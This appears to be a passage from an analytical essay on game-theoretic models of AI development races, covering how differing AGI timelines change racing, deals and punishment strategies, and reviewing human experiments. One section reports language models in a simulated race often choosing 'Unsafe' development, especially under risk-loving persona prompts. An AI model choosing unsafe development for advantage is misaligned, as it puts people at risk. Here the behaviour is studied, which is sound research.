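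Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which starts with an Automated Coder and ends with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The share of its computing power that a laboratory puts into research fully determines its arrival date. Catastrophe is random, and so is who wins the commercial prize, although a laboratory that arrives earlier has better odds.

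*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Chance determines which state wins and whether the winner loses control of what it has built.

| Model | What is random | Beliefs | Where a timing belief would enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Arrival of AGI | Shared | Chance of AGI in each round |
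| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Disaster | Shared | Speed at which safety improves |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Disaster | Shared about the danger; doubts about the rival | How soon the technology becomes dangerous |
| Gan | Catastrophe and the winner of the prize | Shared | Length of the takeoff period |
| Roussel and colleagues | The winner and loss of control | Shared | No obvious place |

None of these models lets the two sides openly disagree about how soon the breakthrough will arrive. A limited search found no other published model of AI competition that does, though one may exist. The race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ends with probability 0.2 after each round from the fifth onwards, and this probability is the same for all players.

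A modeller could add different timelines to most of these models, but the timelines would not all be for the same event. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that has gone too far can pause until safety catches up, and the wait is shorter if safety improves quickly. When the firms agree on how fast safety is improving, faster progress makes restraint easier to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm whose rival has stopped continues until the hazard rate reaches the growth rate of its profits. If its profits grow by 10% a year and the hazard rate rises from zero by 2 percentage points a year, it stops after five years. If it thought the hazard was rising half as fast, it would stop after ten. Beliefs about safety progress and the hazard are both about when AI becomes dangerous, and a firm could change either one without changing its forecast for AGI.

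Gan's model is closer to a disagreement about AGI timelines. Each laboratory puts half its computing power into research and gets through the takeoff period in 18 months. A month's delay would lower the total hazard of catastrophe over the period by 0.083, just enough to offset the lower odds of winning the prize and the longer wait. Gan also recalculates the model for a 36-month takeoff with the same overall risk, and a month's delay then lowers the total hazard by 0.104. If one laboratory expected 18 months and another 36, and they agreed about how much a head start improves the odds of winning, the first would be content with the current pace and the second would want to slow down.

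### Certainty that superintelligence is possible

Roussel and colleagues conclude that certainty about the possibility of superintelligence encourages racing. In their formulas, uncertainty is the noise in a contest that somebody always wins, so this is not a result about timelines. When there is less noise, a small advantage is more likely to decide the contest, and a state therefore gains more by cutting corners on safety.

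Their formulas give the size of the effect. Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and racing carries the 15% risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assume. At a noise level of 0.1, a state will pause when its rival pauses only if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. At a noise level of 0.2, that threshold falls to 0.8 times. If the rival races, the thresholds for pausing are 8.9 times at the lower noise level and 2.2 times at the higher one. A frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 on their scale will pause at either noise level if the laggard does, however bad it thinks losing control would be, so the conclusion applies mainly to close rivals and laggards.

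Adding a probability that superintelligence is possible at all wouldn't change either state's choice. If nobody can build it, racing and pausing have the same payoff in this model, so the probability shrinks the difference in expected payoff without changing which option is better. A belief about timing would matter here only if holding back brought some benefit while the race lasted, as it does in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game.

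### The repeated game with two timelines

In Abraham and colleagues' game, the country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other gets AGI first with probability x, below one half. Accelerating means putting less work into reducing risks, so if either country does it, both lose c when AGI arrives.

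In each round without AGI, the countries also earn something from ordinary progress in AI. Each receives C if both hold back and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it receives F and the other receives E.

Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. On average, p/(1 − p) rounds pass before the round in which it arrives, so a country's expected total is its expected payoff when AGI arrives plus p/(1 − p) times its earnings per round.

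Suppose the rival is holding back. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also brings on the cost c. Its earnings in each round change from C to F. It does better to hold back if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Abraham and colleagues derive this condition for countries that share one p, and they list differing perceptions as future work. The results below are new calculations that give each country its own p and assume open disagreement.

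Let A be 12, B be 2, x be 0.3 and c be 1. Being more likely to come first is then worth 2, or 1 after subtracting c. A country that holds back earns 0.25 a round whatever its rival does, and one that accelerates earns nothing, so C − F is 0.25. The condition becomes (1 − p)/p < 4, which holds if p is above 0.2. A country that expects a 30% chance of AGI in each round will therefore accelerate, and one that expects a 5% chance will hold back.

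If the rival is already accelerating, the country will pay c whatever it does. Accelerating raises its chance of being first from x to one half and changes its earnings from E to D. It holds back if

((1 − p)/p) × (0.5 − x)(A − B) < E − D

In the example, E − D is also 0.25, so the country now holds back only if p is above 0.889, meaning it expects a chance of AGI below 11.1% per round. The table shows each country's expected total, calculated with its own p.

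| | Country expecting 30% | Country expecting 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 7.6 | 11.8 |
| It accelerates alone | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| It holds back alone | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Both accelerate | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The optimist does better by accelerating and the pessimist by holding back, whatever the other does. So if each country sticks to one choice, only the optimist accelerates in the only equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues write that in all their games a country will want to accelerate if it expects its rival to. That is always true in their one-shot game, but in the repeated game it is false for a country that expects AGI to take long enough and would earn more in the meantime by holding back.

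The harm from a catastrophe doesn't appear in the second condition. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls a similar result the "cancellation effect". In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally whoever caused it. Each player therefore ignores the size of the catastrophe when choosing between deploying first and letting the other do so. In the example, warnings about catastrophe won't affect a country whose rival is already racing, but a change in the country's own timeline might.

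### When there is only one racer

Each country falls into one of three groups, depending on the chance of AGI it expects per round.

| Chance of AGI per round | If the rival holds back | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Below 11.1% | Holds back | Holds back |
| 11.1% to 20% | Holds back | Accelerates |
| Above 20% | Accelerates | Accelerates |

With these payoffs, one country races alone only if it puts the chance above 20% and its rival puts it below 11.1%. A country whose estimate falls between those figures does whatever its rival does, so both race if the rival's estimate is above 20%, and neither does if it is below 11.1%. If both estimates fall between the two figures, either both countries race or both hold back.

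Whether disagreement restrains the race again depends on what it is compared with. If the optimist and the pessimist both adopted the average of their estimates, 17.5%, they would be in the middle group, so either both or neither might race.

If the median forecast is m rounds, the chance of getting through m rounds without AGI is one half, so p is 2^(−1/m). With rounds of one year, the two thresholds correspond to median waits of 3.1 and 5.9 years. The April forecasts by Kokotajlo and Lifland had medians of 2.25 and 4.25 years, which imply yearly chances of arrival of 27% and 15%. A country with the first forecast would race whatever its rival did, while one with the second would race only in response. The payoffs are invented and the forecasts are for an Automated Coder rather than AGI, but the example shows that a two-year gap can put rivals in different groups.

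The result also depends on how much a country can earn if it stays out of the race. If the racer's better models took most of the other country's customers, E would fall towards D. At 5%, the pessimist would start racing once E − D fell below about 0.105. Timelines can also stop mattering when the rival is holding back. If c were above 2, no country would race first, however soon it expected AGI, because it would also earn more in the meantime by holding back.

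One weakness of this model is that accelerating doesn't bring AGI sooner. Suppose instead that each accelerating country raises the chance of AGI per round by a fifth of its original value, and that each later round counts for 5% less than the one before. The thresholds then fall from 20% and 11.1% to 15.6% and 8.1%, because racing now also makes the prize arrive sooner. The country expecting 30% still races, and the one expecting 5% still holds back. Discounting alone wouldn't change the thresholds, because it scales the payoffs from both choices equally.

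### A deal that only the pessimist wants

The pessimist has more reason to want an agreement. If both countries held back, the pessimist's expected total would rise from 8.75 to 11.75, because it would have an even chance of being first and neither country would suffer a loss from catastrophe. The optimist's total would fall by 0.42, because its rival already holds back and an agreement would only take away its advantage.

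The pessimist could pay the optimist to slow down. A single payment of between 0.42 and 3 at the start would leave both better off by their own estimates. A payment in every round would not, because the optimist expects only 2.3 rounds before AGI arrives and would need at least 0.18 a round, whereas the pessimist expects 19 and would pay at most 0.16.

The single payment is risky for the pessimist, since the optimist could take the money and race anyway. The pessimist can avoid this risk by promising to pay when AGI arrives, provided that the optimist has held back until then. If the countries discount the future, this promise seems cheap to the pessimist and valuable to the optimist, because the pessimist expects AGI to arrive later than the optimist does.

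Tan proposes making the winner share the prize, which would reduce the reward for being first. In the example, if the winner had to give the loser slightly more than 1 of its 12, the optimist would hold back as long as its rival did. But a country that expected AGI to give its owner lasting dominance would have good reason to doubt that the winner would keep a promise to share.

### Can a sceptic punish cheating?

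Countries can also enforce an agreement by threatening to race if the other side does. Abraham and colleagues study a "grim trigger", in which both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. In the example, a country that keeps the agreement expects 7 + 0.25p/(1 − p). A country that cheats races alone for one round and then faces a racing rival, so it expects 6 + 2(1 − p). Keeping the agreement is better if the country thinks the chance of AGI is below about 59% per round, so even the optimist would comply if it believed the threat.

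*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that agreements of this kind rely on a game that continues indefinitely, while superintelligence would end it. In Abraham and colleagues' model, an ending at an unknown date weakens an agreement without making it impossible. The value of future cooperation falls as the expected chance of AGI per round rises, and above 59% in their example it is too low to sustain the agreement. The objection is therefore strongest when rivals have very short timelines.

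The optimist has no reason to believe the pessimist's threat to race if the optimist cheats. Abraham and colleagues assume that a country facing a permanent racer will race too, but the pessimist expects 8.75 from holding back and only 6 from racing.

The threat of a temporary punishment can still deter the optimist almost as well as a permanent one. Suppose that after any cheating both countries accelerate for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreement, and that the count restarts if either fails to race during the punishment. The pessimist would race for up to 14 rounds to restore the agreement, because it expects many more rounds of cooperation afterwards. The optimist thinks AGI has a 99% chance of arriving within those 14 rounds, so for it the punishment lasts practically the rest of the race.

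The pessimist has to notice the cheating quickly. The optimist would do better to cheat if it could race alone for five rounds before the punishment began, but not if it had only four. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar problem in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when a firm's newest capabilities stay secret until it deploys them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can react, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

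Better monitoring doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, if each firm has only moderate trust in the other, faster detection can give both a reason to keep going until they confirm that the other has stopped. This can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately, though that equilibrium returns once detection is fast enough.

An agreement also has to limit the research itself. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it is voluntary and doesn't restrict how fast they develop AI. In his model, each company therefore has as much to gain from speeding up as before. Better safety work lowers the risk, but the companies offset some of that reduction by racing faster.

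### News that persuades the slower side

Suppose something raises the pessimist's estimate from 5% to 15%. The pessimist still expects AGI much later than the optimist does, but it is now in the middle group and will race because its rival does. The optimist's expected total falls from 8 to 6, so it has good reason to keep its rival sceptical, as it did in the race for one breakthrough.

The same news makes an agreement easier to reach. Now that both sides would race without one, the optimist would gain 1.58 from mutual restraint instead of losing 0.42, so it no longer needs a payment to agree. The former pessimist would gain 2.42. Its threat to race permanently is also credible now, because it would expect 6 from racing against a racer and only 5.4 from holding back. Persuading a sceptic that AGI may be close is therefore dangerous if the two sides have no way to negotiate or verify an agreement,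 but it could lead them to negotiate if they do.

The original disagreement keeps one side out of the race as long as it remains sceptical, but how much safety this provides depends on where the danger comes from. In Abraham and colleagues' model, one racer brings the same catastrophic harm as two, so the sceptic's restraint makes nobody safer. In Gan's model, each of three laboratories adds to the danger. If one cuts its research to the level that would be best for them jointly, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, partly because the others also slow down a little. If all three did the same, it would fall to 6%, so one sceptic provides just over a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would.

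A laggard could choose to stay out of the race for safety's sake even if it expected AGI soon. The essay *pause from behind losing heroically* argues that, under certain conditions, the laggard's best move is to stop racing and credibly signal that it has stopped. If the leader no longer fears being overtaken, it can spend longer on safety. In Abraham and colleagues' game, this would work on a leader in the middle group, which races only if its rival does, but not on the optimist at 30%, which races either way.

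The opposing view is that disagreement only delays the pessimist's entry, because the leader's progress will eventually persuade the pessimist to race. Whether that happens before AGI arrives depends partly on the true chance of AGI in each round. Suppose that each round without AGI has a 20% chance of producing a demonstration convincing enough to make the pessimist race. If the true chance of AGI is 30% a round, there is a 68% chance that AGI arrives first and the pessimist never joins. If the true chance is 5%, that probability is only 21%, so the disagreement probably just delays the two-sided race. Disagreement is therefore more likely to keep the pessimist out until AGI arrives if the optimist is right.

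A sceptic that changes its mind late may also be too far behind for racing to help much. Suppose that, because of the leader's head start, accelerating would raise the sceptic's chance of being first from 20% to 30%, instead of from 30% to 50%. The sceptic would then race only if it put the chance of AGI above 20% a round, rather than above 11.1%. News that raised its estimate from 5% to 15% would have led it to race early on, but would no longer be enough.

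*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) reaches a related conclusion by simulating two competing economies. A follower gains much more by intervening while the gap is small than after it has widened. If the leader's advantage comes from deploying AI widely and reinvesting the profits, the follower can still delay or avoid being dominated. If the advantage comes from AI rapidly improving itself, intervention rarely helps once that process is established. Sytsma assumes that AGI is safe and reliable, so the simulations don't show whether a late second racer would also make a disaster more likely.

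A late convert might also turn to sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other's work. In the simplest version, both would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Later versions add preemptive strikes, which make the rivalry less stable. Counting only the countries that join the race would then understate the danger of convincing a sceptic, because a country that can't catch up may still be able to stop its rival.

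News can also change the optimist's mind. In Abraham and colleagues' model, each country is certain of its p and learns nothing from rounds without AGI. Suppose instead that the optimist is unsure, and holds its estimate of 30% as firmly as if it had seen AGI arrive in three rounds out of ten. After six more rounds without AGI, its estimate would fall to three in sixteen, or 19%. It would then be in the middle group, and if the pessimist was still holding back, neither country would have a reason to race.

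## Compare the predictions with experiments and with firms

The staged-race models predict that rivals spend most when they are level and near the finish, and that a laggard eases off unless it is much more optimistic than the leader. In every version with yearly bills, the side that expects success sooner should spend more than an otherwise identical rival in the same position. Checking the first two predictions requires knowing which firm is ahead, which outsiders rarely know. Checking the third also requires knowing what each firm believes. Belleflamme describes the literature on patent races as mainly theoretical. Some critics call its models "highly stylized and counterfactual", and Belleflamme accepts the first charge but thinks the second is hard to establish.

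### Laggards who keep going

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the players' positions and can see what each player spends. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people play ten two-player races each, for a total of 470 races. The first player to reach 16 points won a prize of 20. In each round, a player could stand still, gain one point at a cost of 0.2, or gain two points at a cost of 0.8. If both players invested, each got an extra point, to represent what firms learn from each other's research.

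In equilibrium, tied rivals always buy two points. A player who leads by two or more buys one, and the player behind quits. The table gives the average number of points players actually bought.

| Position at the start of the round | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The averages are in the predicted order, but the laggards spent far more than they would have if they had given up. Some were only one point behind, and in theory those players have a reason to gamble on catching up. But players also wasted effort in races that began with a gap of two or four points, in which the laggard should have quit at once. Persisting was cheap, since a single point cost only 1% of the prize, but players who started ahead still won about 95% of the time.

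Inexperience probably explains part of this. In sessions that began with the short races, laggards' average fell from 0.97 in the first half to 0.59 in the second. In sessions that began with the long ones, it fell from 1.10 to 0.95. The theory also predicted that level players would always tie, but at most 50 of the 94 races with a level start ended in a tie.

Luck played no part in how fast these players advanced, but Zizzo (2002) ran an experiment to test the model in Harris and Vickers' *Racing with Uncertainty*, in which progress is uncertain, and found only limited support for it. Level players invested more as they neared the finish, but players generally invested more as they made progress, for reasons Zizzo could not explain. Leaders invested no more than laggards unless the laggard was far behind, and they did not end up racing almost alone as the gap widened. Harris and Vickers'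 equilibrium already allows for a laggard's hope of a run of luck, so that hope does not by itself explain why the results differed from the theory.

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with no fixed end and several prizes. In theory, a small change in the conditions can decide whether rivals keep competing or one of them takes a lasting lead and total research falls. Players in the experiment responded much less to such changes than the theory predicts, and most treatments tended towards a lasting lead. An earlier version, *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (2008), reports that investment was highest when the rivals were close. The first version, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), found that players invested more on average than the theory predicted.

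Breitmoser and colleagues explain the results with a quantal response version of Markov perfect equilibrium. Players choose better options more often but not always, and they make a mistake more often when it reduces their payoff only slightly. This also fits Kassab and Xie's laggards, whose mistakes had similarly small effects, and when the best choice is to spend nothing, every mistake means spending too much.

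Whether laggards become discouraged also depends on what they can still win. Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, compared one large prize, which took past performance into account, with a series of small prizes. The large prize intimidated laggards. With the small prizes, laggards worked harder than leaders who had made the same effort in the first period, which Klein and Schmutzler call a revenge effect. A laboratory that expected further prizes after the first breakthrough might therefore persist when single-prize models predict it would give up.

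Kassab and Xie also review two experiments that changed the terms of competition. Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that tougher competition in the product market made level firms do more research and laggards do less. Silipo (2005) let players choose between cooperating and researching independently. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started unevenly, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

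### An AI race played by people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played rival companies. The analysis covered 338 participants in 172 pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned 1.4 more points that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

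The winner, but not the loser, could lose all its points for having chosen Unsafe. The probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, if it had always chosen Unsafe, and half that if it had chosen Unsafe half the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%. A separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

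The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When the players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. If both had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This second result is fragile, because it is narrowly statistically significant when the analysis includes the player's first choice and not significant when it doesn't. The published coefficients also imply that the result reverses if the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, in which case each step of lead was associated with about 19% higher odds of choosing Unsafe.

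Even if laggards do choose Unsafe more often, they may not be trying to catch up. Since only a winner can suffer a setback, a player who is sure to lose can choose Unsafe in every remaining round and collect the extra points at no risk. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to fear of falling behind, but a laggard who had given up would make the same choice. Making the loser bear the risk too would help separate the two motives.

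We can learn little about timelines from the experiment, because every player knows the same rule for when the race will end. The players' choices don't affect that rule, much as they don't affect when AGI arrives in Abraham and colleagues' model. Giving the two players different estimates of when the race will end would let the experiment test the effect of timelines.

### The same race played by language models

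*Humans Are More Diverse* compared how seven language models and people played the same two-player game, using 60 records of play from each model and 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but about half of its records fitted none of the eleven common patterns of play that the researchers identified. People showed all eleven patterns, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three.

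The models also responded to different things. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on the gap between the players, while two Gemini models' choices depended most on the level of risk.

A model can produce plausible moves without keeping track of the game. The researchers tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Its choices also depended on how the researchers presented the game. When they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and set the game in different stories, some stories changed its choices by up to 34 percentage points if P meant Safe, but none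 did if Q meant Safe.

The researchers told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive loved risk. The boldest description produced 50 to 98 percentage points more Unsafe choices than the most cautious one, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to Unsafe play. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use language models as stand-ins for governments. A model told to play a Chinese official who doubts that AGI is near would probably act out that description, which would show what the model associates with such an official, not what a real one would do.

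The study gives some evidence about how the models themselves might behave if someone let them make such choices, but the results apply only to the tested models and prompts. The human experiment is not direct evidence about governments either, because its players were individuals making quick decisions for small sums, with no ministries, voters or allies to consult.

### Confident chief executives

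Races are hard to find outside the laboratory because a firm that loses may never reveal that it took part. The telephone is a famous exception, since Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed with the patent office on the same day. An article on IPWatchdog, a website about patents, describes a method that its author and Jeffrey Kuhn devised to identify real patent races. This method could help show which firms were racing, but a researcher would still need another source for what their leaders believed.

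Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, inferred chief executives' beliefs from how they handled the stock options they received as part of their pay. These options give the right to buy shares at a fixed price. The data cover 627 chief executives at 290 large American firms from 1980 to 1994. An executive whose wealth already depends on the firm should usually cash in options once the share price has risen far enough. Galasso and Simcoe therefore classified an executive as overconfident if she still held options five years before they expired, even though the shares had risen by at least 67%. They classified 168 executives as overconfident and 136 as not overconfident. They could not classify the other 323, mostly because those executives had served too briefly or their firms' shares had not risen enough.

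The arrival of an overconfident executive was associated with 25% to 35% more patents, weighted by citations from later patents. Research spending, the data's closest measure of effort, was 17% to 18% higher. Both results fit the race with yearly bills, in which a laboratory that overrates its own ability works harder. The association with patents was also stronger in industries with thin profit margins, where competition is presumably tougher. This only weakly supports Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's result that overconfidence can raise effort in crowded contests, because thin margins don't show how many firms are racing for the same discovery.

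Boards might also hire confident executives when the firm is about to innovate anyway. Galasso and Simcoe looked at 28 cases in which an overconfident executive replaced one who was not known to be overconfident. Weighted patents rose by 55% more than after other changes of executive. Patenting had already been growing about twice as fast at the firms that hired overconfident executives, although with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Success could also make executives confident. But when Galasso and Simcoe separated the years before and after an executive first held on to her options, patents increased significantly only in the later years.

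An executive may also keep her options because she has inside information, likes risk or puts things off. Galasso and Simcoe rely on earlier work by Malmendier and Tate, who considered these explanations and found that executives who kept their options earned no unusual returns from waiting. That makes inside information unlikely, but it doesn't show what the executives were optimistic about. Galasso and Simcoe's model concerns an executive who overrates her talent. An executive who merely expected the technology to arrive soon might keep her options too, because she would think the market undervalued her firm.

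These two kinds of optimist would disagree about the value of a rival's shares. In the earlier race for a single breakthrough, the pessimist valued its own place at 0.97. Recalculated with the optimist's λ, that place is worth 2.2, so an optimist about the technology should think both firms' shares are cheap. An executive who overrates only her own ability should instead think her rival's shares are expensive. Executives' purchases of competitors' shares, or simply their published forecasts, would therefore reveal more about their timelines than their options do.

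### An experiment with two clocks

None of the race experiments that Kassab and Xie review gives the two players different beliefs about the arrival rate. Kassab and Xie were not looking for such an experiment, so one may exist, but running one would be worthwhile either way.

The obvious design, telling one player that λ is 0.2 and the other that it is 0.05, doesn't work because it deceives at least one of them. Showing the players different evidence instead creates private information rather than open disagreement.

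The experimenter can avoid both problems because rivals who disagree only about the technology still agree on the odds of who will succeed next. So she can use one sequence of successes for the pair and give each player a separate clock. If the players choose efforts x and y, a computer picks who succeeds next with odds of x to y, then draws the time that passes on each clock, using a hazard of 0.2(x + y) for the optimist and 0.05(x + y) for the pessimist. Each player pays research bills for the time on her own clock, and her prize and bills lose value at 5% a year on that clock. Both players know all the rules, so nobody is misled. Their expected earnings are exactly those in the two-stage race between the optimist and the pessimist.

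The table gives the predicted efforts for a prize of 10 and a yearly cost of x²/2. The figures for the mixed pair come from the earlier two-stage race, and those for the matched pairs are new calculations by the same method.

| Successes still needed | Two optimists | Two pessimists | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two each | 0.70 each | 0.08 each | Optimist 0.59, pessimist 0.07 |
| Leader one, laggard two | Leader 0.97, laggard 0.50 | Leader 0.42, laggard 0.06 | Optimist leads: 0.80 against 0.05. Pessimist leads: 0.43 against 0.61 |
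| One each | 1.40 each | 0.43 each | Optimist 1.11, pessimist 0.45 |

The most distinctive prediction is that the laggard works harder than the leader only when a pessimist leads an optimist. Laggards in past experiments worked harder than the theory predicted, so the experimenter should compare the mixed pairs with the matched ones. If people simply dislike being behind, laggards will work harder than predicted in every kind of pair. If the theory is right, the laggard's effort relative to the leader's will be much higher when a pessimist leads an optimist than in either matched pair.

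Kassab and Xie's results allow a rough estimate of how many people this would take. Efforts in their experiment also ran from 0 to 2, and the spread of players' averages suggests a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the two players' efforts are independent, about 25 pairs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between mixed and matched pairs. Showing that the optimistic laggard puts in more effort than the pessimistic leader would take about 100 mixed pairs, because the predicted gap is only 0.18. The experimenter should start some races with the pessimist already ahead, because a pessimist would rarely take the lead from a level start.

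The predicted eight-to-one ratio at the start would be hard to reproduce because the pessimist's predicted effort is so close to zero that most mistakes would raise it. If each player spent 0.3 more than predicted, the ratio would fall to 2.4. A larger prize would help by moving both predicted efforts further from zero.

A version with a single breakthrough could test whether the timing of payment matters. Some players would pay yearly bills, and others would pay 5 per unit of effort at the start. A pessimist who faces an optimist instead of another pessimist should exert 4% more effort when paying yearly and 25% less when paying at the start. A small sample could not reliably detect the 4% rise, but the experimenter could check whether pessimists reduce their effort only when they pay in advance.

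The clocks would show whether people respond to the incentives that disagreement creates, but not whether they act on beliefs they formed themselves. To test that, the experimenter could show both players the same short run of trials from a process with an unknown success rate and pay them for accurate forecasts. The players would then see each other's forecasts, make new ones, and race on a single clock at the true rate.

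Players who forecast early success may also love to compete, so each player should race against several opponents. In a race for one breakthrough, an optimist should spend less against a pessimist than against another optimist. The second forecasts, made after players see their rivals' forecasts, would also show how they interpret disagreement. Both players have seen the same trials, so one who revises her forecast must think her rival read the evidence better. If both keep their original forecasts, they openly disagree, and the experimenter can use those forecasts directly in the equations to predict each player's effort.
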